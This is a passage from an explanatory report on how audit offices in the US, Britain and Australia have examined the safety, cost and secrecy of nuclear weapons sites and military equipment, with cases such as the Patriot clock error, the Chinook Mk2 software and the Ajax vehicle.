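GAO's work still mattered to the outcome. It gave Glenn and others years of documented failures, many from plants that had nothing in common with Chernobyl, so the department could not answer them merely by arguing that its reactors were different. GAO also told Congress what an effective safety body would need. Peach listed five requirements:

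- independence from the department
- technical expertise, among the staff as well as the leaders
- the ability to review plants whenever necessary, with access to records
- authority to make the department respond to its recommendations
- public reporting of findings that are not classified

Congress could use these tests to judge the alternatives. In early 1988 the department was relying on its new advisory committee for outside advice. Fultz testified that the committee failed at least two of the tests, because it was too close to the department and could not require a response to its recommendations.

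The board that Congress created has five members, all experts in nuclear safety. It can investigate, subpoena documents and make recommendations that the Energy Secretary must answer. Some members of Congress had wanted it to have the power to suspend operations at dangerous plants, but others feared that this would interfere with weapons production. Offenhauer reports that the Secretary accepted every formal recommendation in the board's first two decades. Her history was written under an agreement with the board, and accepting a recommendation does not guarantee that it is carried out. Still, the board got a much better response than GAO had received when it called for outside review.

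Congress initially excluded Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, from the board's oversight. GAO's *Attention to Health and Safety Needed at Pantex* (1991) found that the plant had one of the highest rates of injury and lost workdays in the weapons complex, and the same kinds of safety problems that had led GAO to call for outside oversight elsewhere. Congress extended the board's authority to Pantex later that year.

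GAO then audited the board itself. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1991) found that in its first year the board had made recommendations on four major sites but had trouble hiring technical staff. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1994) reported that by March 1994 the board and the department's internal reforms had improved safety, but GAO wanted an assessment of how well the new controls worked.

### Accidents at the weapons laboratories

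The problems of the 1980s persisted in 2007, when GAO reviewed safety at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories that design and maintain American nuclear weapons. Contractors run them for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons since 2000.

GAO's *Nuclear and Worker Safety* (2007) was based on visits to all three laboratories and nearly 100 reports by accident investigators, the department's inspectors, the Safety Board and others. The auditors counted nearly 60 accidents or near misses since 2000 that were serious enough for a formal investigation. Nobody had died, but some people came close. In 2002 two researchers at Los Alamos switched an experiment from 4% to 100% chlorine gas without a proper hazard review. They ran from the room seconds before an explosion knocked out pieces of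 the walls and ceiling.

Some accidents repeated earlier ones. In 2000 a leak from a glove box at Los Alamos exposed several workers to plutonium, at least four of them at levels far above the annual limit. A similar leak two years earlier had come from the same glove box and involved some of the same people. Los Alamos shut down most of its operations in 2004 because of safety and security problems. The shutdown cost between $121 million and $370 million in lost productivity. Livermore closed its plutonium facility the next year. Fifteen of the accidents in GAO's count happened after these shutdowns.

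GAO traced the accidents to lax attitudes toward safety rules, a failure to learn from earlier accidents, and weak supervision by NNSA, which had only about 100 staff at each laboratory to oversee thousands of contractor employees. Investigators had described each accident separately. By reading their reports together, GAO could show that the same causes recurred at different laboratories. But this method works only after accidents have happened and someone has investigated them.

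NNSA thought GAO's criticism was unfair. Kane, speaking for NNSA, called the record "favorably impressive" given the number of employees, the years covered and the hazards of the work, according to Government Executive's *GAO cites 'persistent safety problem' at nuclear weapons labs* (2007). His point about the numbers was reasonable, because a count of accidents does not show whether the laboratories were more dangerous than similar workplaces. The auditors replied that NNSA could not show its safety efforts were working either, because it did not measure their results.

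GAO made four recommendations, including better measures of safety and an annual progress report to Congress. NNSA generally agreed with them in its comments on the draft. A few months later, NNSA said it already had suitable procedures and considered the matter closed. GAO lists all four recommendations as not implemented.

### Who checks the checkers?

In 2008 GAO examined whether the department's internal safety office was independent enough, as it had in its 1981 audit. The department had reorganized the office again in 2006. GAO judged the office against a list of requirements much like Peach's and found that it fell short on every one. The office had no part in reviewing the safety analyses of new nuclear facilities and no staff at the sites. It also did not know that 31 of the department's 205 high-hazard nuclear facilities lacked safety documents that met rules from 2001.

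GAO had identified 31 facilities with inadequate paperwork, but Congress could not tell from this which of them, if any, was likely to have an accident, because the quality of a plant's documents does not show whether the plant is well built or has a cracked pipe.

In its safety work on the weapons complex, GAO mostly examines whether somebody competent and independent is checking the plants, and much less often whether a particular plant is safe. This approach suits auditors' skills and lets them describe faults in public without revealing how a weapon works. The findings also apply to hazards nobody has thought of yet, because a department that does not follow up on broken alarms at Hanford will probably not follow up on other faults.

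However, agencies can easily put off acting on this kind of finding. An operator has to do something about a reactor if an engineer says its cooling system may not prevent a meltdown, but the department argued for four years after 1981 about an audit finding that its safety office reported to the wrong official. The two kinds of work are most effective together. GAO showed that the department could not be relied on to supervise itself, and the Academy's engineers then found specific faults that showed the consequences.

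### Late buildings and old hazards

GAO has had less trouble judging the weapons program's costs and schedules. In 1989 the administration said it could have new tritium reactors in South Carolina and Idaho running within ten years for $6.8 billion. GAO officials told a House panel that the Energy Department had understated how long the reactors would take, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. A-Reactor Plans 'Unrealistic,' Panel Is Told*. The department never built the reactors.

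NNSA is trying to restart production of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads. The law requires it to be able to make at least 80 a year by 2030, a date NNSA has said it will miss. GAO reported in January 2023 that NNSA had neither a comprehensive schedule nor a full cost estimate for the effort, which involves dozens of projects at several sites. GAO estimated from budget documents that the effort could cost at least $18 billion to $24 billion.

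Delay can be a safety problem. At Rocky Flats, the department put up a new plutonium building to reduce workers' exposure to radiation and protect the public in an earthquake or high winds. The building had so many technical and design faults that it never became fully operational. Peach testified in 1987 that the department was still processing plutonium in the old buildings the new one was meant to replace. Even a budget audit can therefore uncover a hazard if the auditors ask what people will use in the meantime.

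### Britain's nuclear sites

British auditors have written mostly about money and delay. In 2018 the NAO published a review of the whole Defence Nuclear Enterprise, which includes the submarines, the warheads, and the organizations that build and support them. It found that the Ministry of Defence's plans for the next ten years cost £2.9 billion more than its budget. The review was meant to help Parliament understand a complicated set of programs, and it did not assess whether individual sites were safe.

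The NAO looked more closely at construction in January 2020, examining a warhead assembly plant at Burghfield in southern England, a factory in Derby for submarine reactor cores and a submarine assembly building at Barrow in the northwest. Together the projects were £1.35 billion over their original budgets, and their delays ranged from about two to six years. One of the main causes was that builders had started work before the designs were mature, the same kind of overlap that GAO had criticized in the F-35. The ministry had also signed contracts that left it to pay for most of the overruns.

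The plant at Burghfield had the longest delay, at six years. It is supposed to replace older buildings where workers assemble and take apart warheads, so the delay keeps workers in those buildings six years longer. As at Rocky Flats, the auditors' schedule figures are also relevant to safety, although they do not show how much more dangerous the old buildings are.

AWE, the warhead company, runs Burghfield and the nearby site at Aldermaston. The ministry took direct control of AWE from a private consortium in 2021, so the quality of the company's records mattered more to the ministry's own accounts. The C&AG qualified his opinion on those accounts for 2024–25 because he lacked evidence for AWE's assets under construction, recorded at more than £6 billion. He did not find that the money was missing or the buildings unsafe.

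Poor financial records are a reason to check a site's engineering records, because a safety inspector also needs to know exactly what the builders have put up and how it differs from the design. They do not prove that the engineering records are poor too.

Two regulators do this technical work in Britain. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which oversees civil nuclear power, also licenses AWE's sites and can take legal action against the company. It has no authority over the design of the warheads, which the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator oversees. That regulator is part of the Ministry of Defence and is therefore less independent than GAO would have wanted in 1981.

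The ministry used to release edited versions of the defense regulator's annual reports. In them, the regulator repeatedly warned that the nuclear program was short of qualified engineers, a problem that affects both safety and schedules. The ministry stopped publishing them in 2017, citing national security. Since then the public has been able to read how far a warhead plant is over budget, but not the ministry's own inspectors' assessments of the nuclear program's safety. The government plans to set up a Commons committee on nuclear spending, which could ask to see the reports in private, though ministers would have to agree to share them.

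## Have auditors found faults in complex machines and software before they did harm?

Auditors have rarely been the first to find a technical fault. Operators, testers, soldiers or engineers noticed it first in the cases with good public records, and the audit office examined it later, sometimes after people had died. Auditors have done better at warning that a program was poorly placed to find its own faults, as GAO did with the nuclear weapons plants, and a few of those warnings came before an accident.

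### A third of a second at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot missile battery protecting the nearby air base never fired at the Scud. Howard Wolpe, who chaired a House subcommittee, asked GAO whether software was to blame. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) concluded that it was and explained the fault.

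After a Patriot's radar detects an object, the computer predicts where the object would be a moment later if it were a Scud. The system then looks only inside the range gate, a small window around that position. If the object appears there, the system treats it as a Scud and can fire. If the range gate is in the wrong place, the Scud passes outside it and the system does not identify it.

The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last radar contact. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the computer had to convert into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut the number short. GAO's figures imply an error of just under one ten-millionth of a second per tick, which adds up over the 3.6 million ticks in 100 hours.

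| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the window (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot officials told GAO that the system loses a Scud once its tracking window has shifted by 50% or more, which happens after about 20 hours of continuous running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

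GAO's distances are based on a missile speed of about 2,000 meters a second, although its text gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or roughly 1,700 meters a second. The discrepancy does not affect the conclusion, because the battery had run about five times too long. GAO's explanation has a bigger gap, because the computer used the interval between two radar contacts, and subtracting one time from the other removes most of the error if both are off by nearly the same amount. Robert Skeel, a specialist in numerical computing, explained in *SIAM News* in July 1992 why the error remained. Programmers adapting the Patriot to faster missiles had added a more accurate time conversion to some parts of the software but not others, so the computer was subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one.

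The Israelis had noticed the problem first. On February 11 they gave the US Army data showing a 20% shift after eight hours, which they had obtained by attaching recorders to their own Patriots. American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down.

The Army could have calculated from the Israeli figure that the Patriot would fail after running for about 20 hours. It did not, because its officials assumed that nobody ran a battery for so long. The Army wrote a software correction and released it on February 16. On February 21 it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting a battery took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

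GAO started work that June. Its auditors interviewed the officials who maintained the software and read the Army's analyses, then checked them independently against the program code and machine instructions. They redid the key calculations in the Army's correction and took part in a simulation in which they shot down Scuds. Their work shows that an audit office can read code when it has the records and staff with the right skills. One of the three staff members GAO listed as major contributors was a computer scientist.

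An audit probably could not have caught the fault in time. Only 14 days passed between the Israeli data and the attack, and GAO often gives an agency longer than that to comment on a draft. An audit before the war could have missed the fault if it had checked the Patriot only against its design requirements. The Army had designed the system to shoot down aircraft in Europe and to operate for only a few hours in one place, so a Patriot that lost its accuracy after 20 hours could still have met them. Auditors might have helped by asking in August 1990, when the Army began adapting the software for the Gulf, whether anyone planned an endurance test like the one the Army ran after the attack.

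GAO soon examined military software more broadly. Its report *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* found that testing was often flawed, because testers used inaccurate models or never tested the whole system together. Such weaknesses can let a clock error go undetected. But GAO described their consequences as delays, higher costs and poor performance, citing an upgrade to the Cheyenne Mountain command center that was running eight years late.

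### The Chinook's engine software

In Britain, the ministry's own testers objected to a helicopter's software, and the ministry put the helicopter into service anyway.

In 1990 the Ministry of Defence hired Boeing to upgrade 32 Chinook transport helicopters to a new standard, the Mk2. The upgrade included a computer system called FADEC, which controls how much fuel the two engines receive. An early version had already caused an engine to run too fast during a ground test in Delaware, damaging a British Chinook, and the ministry took legal action against Boeing and the engine maker. A defense minister told MPs that the software was redesigned before it went into the Mk2, according to Hansard (1999), the record of Parliament.

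The National Audit Office's *Accepting equipment off-contract and into service* (2000) reports that Boscombe Down, the center that tested military aircraft, hired the company EDS-Scicon to check the new software line by line. The company sorted the anomalies it found into four categories by significance, and said that well-developed software should have few or none in the first. In the first 18% of the code, it found 21 in that category and 154 in the second. It then stopped because the way the programmers had written the software made a full check by this method impossible. Computer Weekly's *Chinook report slams flawed MoD procurement methods* gives a total of 485 anomalies of all kinds.

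In October 1993 Boscombe Down advised the ministry that it could not recommend the Mk2 for release and that rewriting the software was essential. It objected that nobody could quantify the risk.

The ministry replied that defense standards did not require the check Boscombe Down preferred, and that the software's designers had reviewed every anomaly and concluded that none made the helicopter unsafe. As a precaution, it also limited the Mk2's weight so that the helicopter could fly on one engine. The weight limit was reasonable, but the review relied on the designers to judge their own work.

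On June 2, 1994, a Chinook Mk2 helicopter flew into a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland, killing all 29 people on board. Senior air force officers found the two pilots grossly negligent.

The National Audit Office published its account in February 2000, more than five years after the crash and more than six after Boscombe Down's advice. The account was a one-page example, in a report on how the ministry accepts new equipment, of a decision on which advisers had disagreed. Collins noted in *NAO report puts software at the heart of Chinook debate* that the report did not mention the crash. The auditors called Boscombe Down's concerns "unsubstantiated" and said the ministry had the right to overrule them as the aircraft's airworthiness authority. They added that the upgrade had arrived on time and under budget and could carry more than the ministry had asked for.

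By the usual standards of a value-for-money study, the Mk2 was a success. The NAO recorded, without objecting, that the ministry bought the aircraft, used it and decided whether it was safe. GAO had made this kind of arrangement its main complaint about the American weapons plants in 1981.

But the report had consequences the auditors may not have intended. Computer Weekly's *Chinook software probe due* reported that it triggered an inquiry by the Public Accounts Committee. Later in 2000 the committee concluded that both the process for accepting the Mk2 and its result were flawed. According to Computer Weekly's *Chinook*, the MPs thought the faults made it very difficult to rule out a technical cause of the crash, and that the software still lacked enough independent assurance. They asked the ministry to set aside the verdict against the pilots.

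The government first replied that it had seen nothing to justify a new inquiry (Hansard, 2000). It set the verdict aside in 2011, after a judge's review found that the evidence did not meet the standard of proof required to blame dead pilots. Nobody has shown that the software caused the crash, and the committee did not claim that it had. But the audit gave the MPs a published account of what the testers had found and how the ministry had responded.

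### Eight helicopters in storage

The ministry was more cautious with its next Chinooks. It ordered 14 in 1995 and had eight modified for special forces as the Mk3. The Mk3s arrived in 2001, but the ministry could not clear them for normal flying. Public Finance's *MoD bought helicopters that can barely fly* (2004) reported the NAO's finding that the £259 million fleet could fly only in clear weather and above 500 feet. Making the helicopters usable would cost another £127 million.

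The main obstacle was again software. To certify an aircraft, the airworthiness staff needed to examine its source code, the instructions that programmers write. *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009), by the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, explains that the ministry could not easily get the code because the original contract was so poorly defined. The software may have worked well, but nobody could demonstrate that it did.

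In 2008, the National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence Chinook Mk3 helicopters* found that the aircraft were still in storage, which had worsened a shortage of helicopters for military operations. The ministry had started one project to make them fit for service, then decided to convert them to the Mk2 standard instead. The auditors concluded that the ministry would not have needed the second project if it had carried out the first more quickly.

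The audits came before any accident, but the airworthiness rules, not the audits, prevented one by keeping the aircraft on the ground. The auditors worked out what the grounding had cost and how the contract had caused it. Their findings were useful to anyone writing the next contract, because a government that does not secure access to its supplier's code will struggle to check later whether the code is safe. The case also shows that grounding an unverified machine has harmful effects, which in wartime may include deaths. A ministry short of helicopters has a real argument for flying the ones it has, and auditors who measure only the delay will tend to strengthen it.

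### Passwords, staffing and clutches

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) comes closer to warning of faults before they did harm. The auditors reviewed reports from Pentagon security testers who, between 2012 and 2017, tried to break into weapons under development and routinely found serious weaknesses. In one test, two people took an hour to get into a system and a day to gain full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One program had corrected only one of the 20 weaknesses that an earlier test had found.

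GAO did not name the weapons, because that would have helped an attacker. Its report was useful for comparing results across weapons. Some managers told GAO that their bad test results were unrealistic and that their systems were secure, but the same result in nearly every weapon tested was harder to dismiss. Congress could not tell from the public report which weapons to worry about, however, and the testers had examined only some systems, under limits that real attackers would not respect. No public record shows whether an enemy had already exploited one of the weaknesses.

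In August 2000, GAO reported that NASA had cut its own Space Shuttle workforce from about 3,000 in 1995 to about 1,800 in 1999. Many key areas lacked enough qualified people, and those who remained showed signs of overwork. GAO thought the cuts had reduced NASA's ability to support the shuttle safely. On February 1, 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven.

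GAO had not warned about the physical cause of the accident, a piece of insulating foam that struck the left wing during launch. NASA's own studies had identified the staffing problem before GAO did, and NASA had already stopped the cuts in December 1999 and begun hiring. The accident board did count years of limited resources and schedule pressure among the organizational causes, so GAO had identified a weakness that probably mattered. But during *Columbia*'s last flight, engineers worried about the foam asked for photographs of the wing and managers refused, as they might have done even with a larger staff.

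GAO's latest safety audit of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane, came after four crashes in 2022 and 2023 had killed 20 American service members. One of the crashes, in California in June 2022, happened because a clutch connecting the engine to the rotor slipped and then gripped again violently, a problem the program had known about since 2010. In December 2025 GAO reported that serious accidents were more frequent in 2023 and 2024 than in the previous eight years. It also found that the program had left known safety risks unresolved for years, and that the military services did not reliably share what they learned from accidents.

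GAO used the program's own list of risks and the services' accident records, much as it had used the investigators' reports on the nuclear laboratories. An auditor could have asked in 2015, for example, how many risks were open and for how long, and someone might then have had to explain why the clutch was still on the list.

### Ajax

Ajax is a family of tracked armored vehicles that General Dynamics builds in south Wales for the British Army, which is buying 589. It is the clearest case of auditors examining a program after one set of injuries and before another.

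The British army had expected its first Ajax vehicles to be ready for operations by July 2020, a date already postponed by three years, but it missed that date and a new one of June 2021. That year the ministry acknowledged concerns about excessive noise and vibration, which may have harmed the crews testing the vehicle. A ministry safety review in December 2021 found failings in how officials had handled those concerns. By March 2022 the ministry had received 26 vehicles. The National Audit Office's *The Ajax programme* (2022), published that month, reported that the noise and vibration problems remained unresolved and that the ministry had no new date for bringing Ajax into service.

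People with direct knowledge had again noticed the problems first. The Defence Secretary had asked a lawyer, Clive Sheldon, to find out what had gone wrong (Ministry of Defence, 2022), and the ministry published his 24 recommendations in June 2023. Sheldon found that the ministry's own scientists had raised technical and safety concerns that colleagues often failed to resolve to their satisfaction, according to Civil Service World's *MoD creates more routes for officials to raise safety concerns following review*. The ministry responded by letting the scientists take such concerns to its chief scientific adviser.

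On November 6, 2025, the ministry declared Ajax ready for initial operations. Later that month commanders stopped an exercise called Titan Storm after 33 soldiers reported symptoms from noise and vibration.

A review for ministers found that officials had not told them everything they knew about the risks before the declaration. Civil Service World's *‘Angry is an understatement’* reports that Luke Pollard, the minister responsible, noted that the advice had left out much of the known risk, "particularly regarding vibration related injuries and historical programme issues". Much of that history had been on the NAO's website for three and a half years. Ministers may not see a published warning when they make a decision, because the officials who prepare their papers can leave it out.

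The Public Accounts Committee took evidence in March 2026, when five of the soldiers were still under medical review, and published its report, *MoD follow-up Spring 2026* (2026), in June. According to UK Defence Journal's *Unrealistic expectations placed on Ajax crews says PAC*, the committee concluded that the ministry had still not resolved the underlying noise and vibration problems and was placing "unrealistic expectations" on how soldiers could operate the vehicle safely.

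The ministry disagrees with the committee about what "safe" means. In April Pollard (2026) told Parliament that army investigators had found no single cause of the symptoms but a combination of factors. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*, the government's formal reply to the committee, adds that both the army investigators and an independent panel considered Ajax safe when soldiers operate and maintain it within the correct limits. Rupert Pearce, the ministry's head of procurement, told a hearing in July that the vehicle had passed every health and safety standard and that its maker counted 40,000 miles of testing (Public Accounts Committee, *Affordability of the Defence Investment Plan*, 2026).

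Both sides can be right, because a vehicle may be safe if its crew keep climbing out to adjust the tension of the tracks, and the crew may be unable to do that under fire. The committee asked whether soldiers could follow the rules while doing their job. An engineering standard does not settle that question, and MPs and auditors can ask it without measuring vibration. The government agreed with the recommendation to explain why the limits were realistic and marked it as implemented in July 2026, but its reply was mostly about trials and planned improvements and did not really answer the question.

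Pearce said the warnings had not got through because, as the ministry had found "to our chagrin," there was no channel for soldiers' comments on the vehicle. He promised a proper system for collecting them, along with automatic track tensioning and other changes over the next 12 to 18 months.

On November 30, 2026, the ministry published another investigation, the Simcock Review. Lynch's *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* (2026) reported that the review found serious safety failures and concluded that soldiers had not been listened to. Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026) reported that the review also found the ministry had declared Ajax ready too early, but saw no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden safety concerns from ministers. On the same day, the ministry added £2.2 billion to the budget, mostly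 for maintaining and operating the vehicles, bringing the total to £8.5 billion.

The NAO identified the right hazard early enough that the ministry could have prevented the injuries of 2025. The ministry worked on the problem for more than three years, then wrongly decided it was under control. An auditor following up in the autumn of 2025 could have compared the advice to ministers with the scientists' and soldiers' complaints. That check requires access to the papers more than knowledge of tracked vehicles.

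### Who noticed first, and when

| Case | Who noticed first | When the audit came | Evidence the auditors used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot clock | Israeli users | After 28 deaths | Army analyses, program code, recalculation and a simulation |
| Chinook Mk2 engine software | Military testers and their contractor | After a crash whose cause remains disputed | Test findings and records of the ministry's decision |
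| Chinook Mk3 | Airworthiness staff | Before any accident, with the aircraft in storage | Contract history and flying restrictions |
| Weapon cybersecurity | Pentagon testers | Before any publicly known attack | Test reports from many programs |
| Shuttle staffing | NASA's internal reviewers | Before the loss of *Columbia* | Workforce figures and internal studies |
| V-22 Osprey | Engineers and crews in the program | After 20 deaths in 2022 and 2023 | Accident records and the program's list of risks |
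| Ajax | Trial crews and ministry scientists | After the first reported harm, before the 2025 injuries | Program records and interviews |

In every case, somebody inside the program or using the machine knew about the problem before the auditors did. This is partly a matter of expertise, but audits also rely on records, so a tester has to write a fault down before auditors can find it. Where nobody had looked for a fault, as with the Patriot's clock before the Israelis recorded it, the auditors would have had no record of it.

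The timing of these audits is harder to interpret because the cases are not a representative sample. They are all famous, most of them because something went wrong. Accidents also prompt audits. Wolpe asked for the Patriot study because 28 people had died, and legislators are more likely to send GAO a request after reading about a crash than after reading about a shortage of test equipment. A list of well-known audits will therefore include too many that came after the harm.

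Hindsight can also make auditors look better at predicting accidents than they are. People remember the shuttle warning because *Columbia* was lost. GAO has criticized staffing and testing in many programs that never had a fatal accident, and people rarely cite those reports as predictions of disaster.

Suppose auditors examine 100 programs and warn that 60 of them have weak testing. Five of the 100 later have a fatal accident, including four that the auditors had warned about. Someone who studied only the accidents would find that the auditors had foreseen four out of five, but 56 of the 60 warnings were not followed by a fatal accident. The programs with warnings did have a higher accident rate, at about 7% against 2.5%, but most managers who ignored a warning would still have had no fatal accident.

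The example leaves out accidents that never happened because someone took the auditors' advice. If a program hires ten more inspectors after an audit and one of them finds a cracked part, the record will show a repair and perhaps an implemented recommendation, but not the crash that the repair prevented. This seriously weakens any conclusion from the table that auditors arrive too late, but it also lets an audit office claim credit for any number of accidents that did not occur. A better test would follow every audited program after its audit and compare it with similar unaudited programs. Even that would be difficult, because auditors choose programs that already look troubled.

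The closest thing to a broad sample is a survey for a 2000 report by Britain's National Audit Office. It covered major equipment that the defence ministry had accepted over five years, 40% of which fully met the military's requirements when it was accepted. The office concluded that the ministry's trials had found most of the performance defects. This supports the impression from the famous cases that auditors find out what happened to test results after testers have found the faults.

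The survey also shows how testers miss faults. Test pilots tried the autopilot thoroughly on a new model of the Sea King rescue helicopter and found nothing wrong. Ordinary pilots moved the seat forward and up to see better, which made them more likely to knock the controls, and this could switch the autopilot off. Trials of the army's RB44 truck in 1989 raised concerns about the brakes. The ministry paid for changes, accepted the truck and bought hundreds. In August 1993 army engineers found that 37 of the 57 trucks they checked tended to veer left when braking at 35 miles an hour, and by the end of that year the army had taken every RB44 off the road.

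The NAO put the ministry's bill for fixing the brakes at about £1.5 million, plus £1.7 million for storage. It did not report whether anyone had been hurt. Its percentages cover shortfalls of every kind, from unreliable sonar to a ship with 13,000 defects, so they cannot be used to work out how common dangerous faults were or how many the auditors helped to catch.

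## Are the findings published, and are they acted on?

GAO publishes most of its reports in full on its website. When an audit relies on secret material, GAO may instead issue a classified or sensitive report. Only readers with the right clearance and a need to know can see a classified report. A sensitive report contains unclassified information that a law or policy restricts, such as a list of weaknesses in a computer network. GAO often writes a public version of these reports.

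The agency under audit decides which information the public version must leave out, because GAO has no authority to clear an agency's secrets for release. GAO publishes a list of its restricted reports, so outsiders can learn that one exists. GAO may report on the most secret weapons only in oral briefings. Its *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal 2025 describes such briefings to the defense committees on the cost, schedule and performance of highly classified aircraft, missiles and space programs.

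### One audit in two versions

GAO issued a sensitive version of *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in February of that year and a public version on March 30, after removing information that the Pentagon deemed sensitive. The auditors examined whether the Pentagon's AI plans were complete, whether it had a full list of its AI activities, and how well its many organizations worked together.

The public version of GAO's report still shows that none of the Pentagon's nine AI strategies and plans fully described the resources and risks involved, and that the Pentagon's list of AI activities left out the classified ones. The Pentagon accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations.

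Readers of the public summary cannot tell what the Pentagon removed, or whether the missing material would make the gaps look better or worse. An agency may have a good reason to withhold a passage that also embarrasses it. A member of Congress with access to both versions can compare them and object, but everyone else has to trust the agency to decide what to withhold from a report about itself.

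### The Hawkei certificate

Australian law lets a minister overrule the auditor on what to publish. In 2015 the government ordered 1,100 Hawkei light armored vehicles for about A$1.3 billion from Thales, a French-owned company that builds them in Australia. The Auditor-General, Grant Hehir, later examined whether the purchase was good value.

Thales went to court to stop Hehir from publishing parts of the audit and asked the government to step in. On June 28, 2018, the Attorney-General, Christian Porter, issued a certificate ordering Hehir to omit several passages. It was the first such certificate under the Auditor-General Act 1997. Porter's grounds were that publication could harm Australia's security, defense or international relations, and that it would unfairly damage commercial interests.

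Hehir disagreed that the passages had to be removed. The Act already requires the Auditor-General to leave out anything he considers contrary to the public interest, so his draft reflected his own judgment of what could be published. He published the rest in September 2018 with a disclaimer, because the certificate prevented him from expressing a clear conclusion on the audit's main question. Australian newspapers reported that the missing passages compared the Hawkei with an American vehicle that might have cost about half as much.

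The commercial ground had some merit. Thales hoped to export the Hawkei, and an official finding that a rival was much cheaper would probably have made that harder. But the same finding would have been the most useful part of the audit for taxpayers. Outsiders cannot assess the security ground because they cannot read the withheld passages.

The Act lets the Auditor-General give the full text to the Prime Minister, the finance minister and the minister responsible for the program, but forbids him to give it to Parliament. Legislators therefore could not read his criticism of the ministers' purchase, even though they were supposed to hold the ministers to account.

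Parliament's Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit held an inquiry and reported in April 2019, but the passages stayed out of the published audit and the Attorney-General kept the power to withhold such material. In late 2020, shortly after the government approved full-rate production, the army suspended use of its Hawkei vehicles because of a brake fault. The missing passages seem to have been about price, and nothing public suggests that they mentioned brakes.

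### Data that governments no longer publish

A government can also keep a finding from the public by restricting the data behind it, with no need to censor an auditor.

In 2017 the US military began classifying figures on the size, losses and performance of Afghan forces that the American inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction had been publishing every quarter. In 2019 it stopped assessing which districts the Afghan government controlled, so the inspector general no longer had even secret figures on district control to report. The Afghan government had asked for some of the secrecy, and the Taliban would certainly have found casualty figures useful, but they already knew which districts they held.

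In early 2022 the Pentagon's operational test office began producing two versions of its annual report, with the fuller one restricted to officials and Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half. The cut may affect auditors more than the restriction did, because GAO can usually get a restricted test report but cannot get the results of a test that the office lacked the staff to oversee.

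In Britain, the Ministry of Defence published a ten-year equipment plan each year, and the NAO assessed whether the ministry could afford it. In 2023 the ministry declined to publish its plan, but the NAO published its assessment and reported a £16.9 billion gap between the plan and the budget, the largest it had found. The ministry produced no plan in 2024, saying it was waiting for a defense review, so the NAO had nothing to assess. In recent years, Australia's annual audit of major defense projects has left out some forecast delivery dates at the defense department's request, which makes it harder for readers to tell how late the projects are.

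Each government had a plausible reason for withholding these figures, but every figure would have helped an outsider judge whether a program was failing. The governments did not need the auditor's consent to withhold them.

### What does a 77% success rate mean?

GAO reported that agencies had implemented 77% of its past recommendations in fiscal 2025, up from 70% the year before. Part of the increase comes from a change in method, because GAO now measures the share implemented after five years instead of four.

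| Year GAO reported | Year of the recommendations | Time allowed | Implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2018 | 4 years | 77% |
| 2023 | 2019 | 4 years | 75% |
| 2024 | 2020 | 4 years | 70% |
| 2025 | 2020 | 5 years | 77% |

The last two rows describe the same recommendations. Agencies took five years to reach the rate with the 2020 batch that they had reached in four with the 2018 batch. GAO disclosed the move to a five-year window and explained that problems had become more complex and involved more agencies, which may well be true. Five years is also a reasonable period for measuring slow reforms. But a program can now ignore a warning for a year longer before doing so lowers the rate.

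GAO counts a recommendation as implemented only if the agency has carried it out in full, GAO staff have verified this, and a senior executive has reviewed the result. However, all recommendations count equally, so correcting a form adds as much to the implementation rate as redesigning a test program. GAO also tries to make feasible recommendations, which is sensible but tends to raise the rate.

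The AI audit shows how much judgment goes into counting recommendations as implemented. GAO has closed six of the seven recommendations as implemented. In one of them, GAO had asked for a plan for the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform on which Pentagon organizations were supposed to develop AI. The Pentagon supplied a roadmap, merged parts of the platform into another system and later dropped the platform. GAO accepted the replacements because they met the same need. That was reasonable, since an abandoned platform does not need a plan, but it is a strange result to count as a success. GAO closed several of the others because the Pentagon had issued a new strategy or guidance, which does not show whether anyone's work changed.

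The seventh recommendation was that the Pentagon settle which of its organizations were responsible for what when they worked together on AI. In August 2026, officials expected to finish this work in April 2027, more than five years after the audit.

FedScoop reported in May 2026 that agencies had implemented about 77% of GAO's recommendations on duplication and cost savings since 2011, but that figure seems to include recommendations that were only partially addressed. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* gives 77% as the share that agencies and Congress had fully or partially addressed, and 72% as the share they had fully addressed.

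An agency can also have a good overall implementation rate and still have stopped acting on the most important recommendations. In a 2026 letter to NASA, quoted in NASA Watch's *Government Accountability Office*, GAO said the agency had implemented 72% of GAO's five-year-old recommendations, not far below the average. But NASA had not implemented any of GAO's priority recommendations since the previous August.

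### Where the savings come from

GAO also credited its work with $62.5 billion in financial benefits in fiscal 2026, almost the same as the year before, when it claimed a return of $68 for every dollar it spent.

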